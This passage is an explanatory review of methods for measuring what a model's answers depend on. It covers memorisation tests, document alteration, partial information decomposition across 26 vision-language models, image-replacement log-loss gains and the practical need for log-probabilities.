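I am cautious about this result. The "seen" passages date from before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, but models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 came out in 2024 and could easily have trained on both. The classifier may partly have detected the age of the articles. Choosing unseen passages on similar topics changed the AUC by less than 0.06, which only partly addresses this concern. On another data set, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of texts coming from different sources, but that would normally make the groups easier to tell apart.

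Yu and colleagues stress that the method doesn't identify the source of a particular answer. Even if a model was trained on a passage, it can still take the answer from the copy in its context.

Altering the document is a more direct test. If someone changes a date in the article and the model's answer changes to match, the answer depended on the document. Liu and colleagues did this on a large scale with incorrect documents, and the steep fall in accuracy shows that Llama often followed the document instead of its memory. The test works only when the document and the model's memory disagree. When they agree, the answer may have no single source, because either one would have been enough.

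### Redundant, unique and joint information

Partial information decomposition gives overlap of this kind its own number. It divides what two inputs tell us about an outcome into four parts:

- Redundant information, R, is available from either input.
- Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from only one of them.
- Joint information, S, is available only from the two together. The literature calls it synergy.

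The table shows the parts, in bits, for three familiar pairs.

| Inputs | Redundant | Unique to the first | Unique to the second | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and its copy X2 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 and the unrelated coin X3 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B, with the exclusive-or label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The four parts add up to the total information. As *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) explains, they also fit the ordinary measures:

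$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1 \qquad I(X_1;Y \mid X_2) = U_1 + S$$

A one-alone score combines redundant and unique information, while a leave-one-out score combines unique and joint information. Removing an image from a model's input is a leave-one-out test, so it can't show whether the image was informative by itself or only together with the question.

Ordinary mutual information doesn't determine the four parts. It provides three equations, for the first input, the second input and the pair, but there are four unknowns. The usual remedy is a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. Consider every imaginary world in which each input has the same relationship to the outcome as in reality, but the inputs may be related to each other differently. Let M be the smallest amount of information that the pair carries about the outcome in any of these worlds. Then

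$$S = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - M \qquad U_1 = M - I(X_2;Y)$$

and the other two parts follow from the equations above. In the exclusive-or case, each coin alone is unrelated to the label. One of the imaginary worlds therefore has a label unrelated to both coins, M is zero, and the whole bit is joint. With X1 and X2, no world can have less than the 0.531 bits that X1 carries alone, so M is 0.531 and nothing is joint.

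### Twenty-six vision-language models

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied this to 26 models that answer questions about pictures. The models came from 11 families and had between 0.5 and 90 billion parameters. The four data sets all had multiple-choice questions, because the method needs a fixed list of outcomes. For each model, the procedure was:

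1. Run the model on the picture and the text, and record its probability for each option.
2. Replace the picture with noise, and record the probabilities again.
3. Restore the picture, replace the text with noise, and record them a third time.
4. Train a small network to search for the imaginary world with the least information, and compute the four parts.

The noise goes into the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the picture and the text inside the model. It has the same mean and spread as real embeddings, so the scale of the input stays normal. But a sequence of random embeddings doesn't correspond to any real picture, and Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the model's behaviour under this kind of masking.

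The outcome Y is the model's own prediction, as in output information, so the four parts describe what determines the model's answers, whether or not they are correct. Xiu and colleagues used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

Redundant information and information unique to the picture were small almost everywhere. This probably reflects the test format more than the models, because the picture can't indicate whether the answer is A or B when noise replaces the question and its options. Also, when the model gave little probability to any of the options, the procedure replaced its prediction with equal probabilities, which contain no information.

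The other two parts varied more. On MMBench, a general test of visual reasoning, and POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is in the picture, joint information made up a large share of the total. On Reefknot, which covers relations between objects, and PMC-VQA, which covers medical questions, that share was much lower and information unique to the text mattered more. The Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 families consistently had more joint information, while the Gemma 3 and Cambrian families depended more on the text.

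In training runs that followed the developers' recipe for LLaVA-1.5, an older model, joint information stayed low during the stage that aligned image embeddings with text. It rose only in the next stage, which trained the model to follow instructions about images.

Xiu and colleagues then removed the images and measured how much accuracy each model lost. The table shows rank correlations across the 26 models.

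| Data set | Joint information and accuracy | Joint information and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.40 |

They take the right-hand column as confirmation that joint information reflects reliance on the image. This result is encouraging, but accuracy could explain part of it. A model that is often right has more accuracy to lose, and on the first two data sets the more accurate models also had more joint information. Comparing models of equal accuracy would be more convincing. Many of the 26 models are also closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

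As a robustness check, Xiu and colleagues summarised the embeddings in three different ways. For two Qwen models, the joint information on MMBench was the same to three decimal places each time. They see this as a sign of stability, but it could also mean that the estimate depends almost entirely on the recorded probabilities rather than the embeddings.

*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) already uses the same formulation to analyse models and to weight training examples. Before people use these estimates to train models, it would be worth testing the estimator on models whose use of images is already known.

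### What should replace a missing picture?

Log-loss gain is simpler than a decomposition and works for free text, but it also requires replacing or removing the picture, and how this is done could affect the result. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) uses a blurred copy, which may still show the main colours and shapes, so the gain could come out too low. *BTS* (2026) deletes the picture's tokens, which removes all visual information but also makes the input shorter than usual.

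Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, score the same text with a plain grey image, with the real image cut into small squares and shuffled, and with the real image intact. The grey image is the same size as the real one. The fall in log loss from grey to shuffled measures what the model gets from the squares regardless of their order, such as colours and textures. The further fall from shuffled to intact measures what it gets from their arrangement, which includes reading any writing in the picture. The two falls add up to the total gain from grey to intact.

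Ge and colleagues used this to study the visual encoder, a separate network that many models use to process pictures before the language model receives them. Some newer models leave it out. When they trained a small model without an encoder on pictures of documents, its log loss fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats per token. Nearly all of this improvement came from predicting text better from other text, rather than from reading the pictures. Replacing the picture with grey never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats.

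The same small model got 0.70 nats (about 1 bit) per token from the arrangement of the picture with a pretrained encoder, compared with 0.06 without one. On digits that had to be read off a document, the picture raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 or 3 percentage points without it. Much larger public models without encoders have closed most of this gap. Gemma 4 12B and two other families of this kind got between 0.53 and 0.76 nats, compared with 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders.

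Grey and shuffled pictures are not normal inputs, so O'Connor and Andreas's warning about damage at test time applies. Ge and colleagues checked the grey image by replacing it with a picture from another case. For the model with the encoder, the total gain on documents was 0.89 nats with the wrong picture and 0.82 with the grey one. The wrong picture may have misled the model slightly, as a shuffled column does in permutation, but the choice of replacement made little difference. The digit test is also reassuring, because a larger gain went with better reading.

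### Which models provide the probabilities?

All these measures require the model's log-probabilities, and most require them for a text that the analyst supplies, such as a reference translation or the correct answer. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can compute these measures. Such models include Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 4 12B, which is among the most recent models measured this way.

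When a model is available only as an online service, the provider decides which probabilities to return, if any. Probabilities for the tokens the model writes show how confident it was in its answer, but they aren't enough to score a different answer or to rescore the same answer after removing a document. Because providers can change what they return, an analyst should check that the service can score supplied text before planning a study.

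If the answers are short, an analyst can ask the same question many times with and without the document and count how often each answer appears. A hundred repetitions give a fair estimate of a probability near one half, but a poor estimate of one near zero, where the log loss is most sensitive. The analyst can also train an open model to predict the closed model's answers, as Frey and Ethayarajh did, although the result may not show what the closed model depends on.

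Models that write out their reasoning before answering create a further difficulty, even when all the probabilities are available. Suppose the reasoning quotes a date from a retrieved document. If the analyst deletes the document but keeps the reasoning, the probability of that date will hardly change, and the document will appear to have contributed nothing. The analyst therefore has to make the model reason again without the document, preferably many times because its reasoning can differ between runs, and average the answer's probability over those runs. This takes far more computation than the two passes that were enough for a translation system in 2021.
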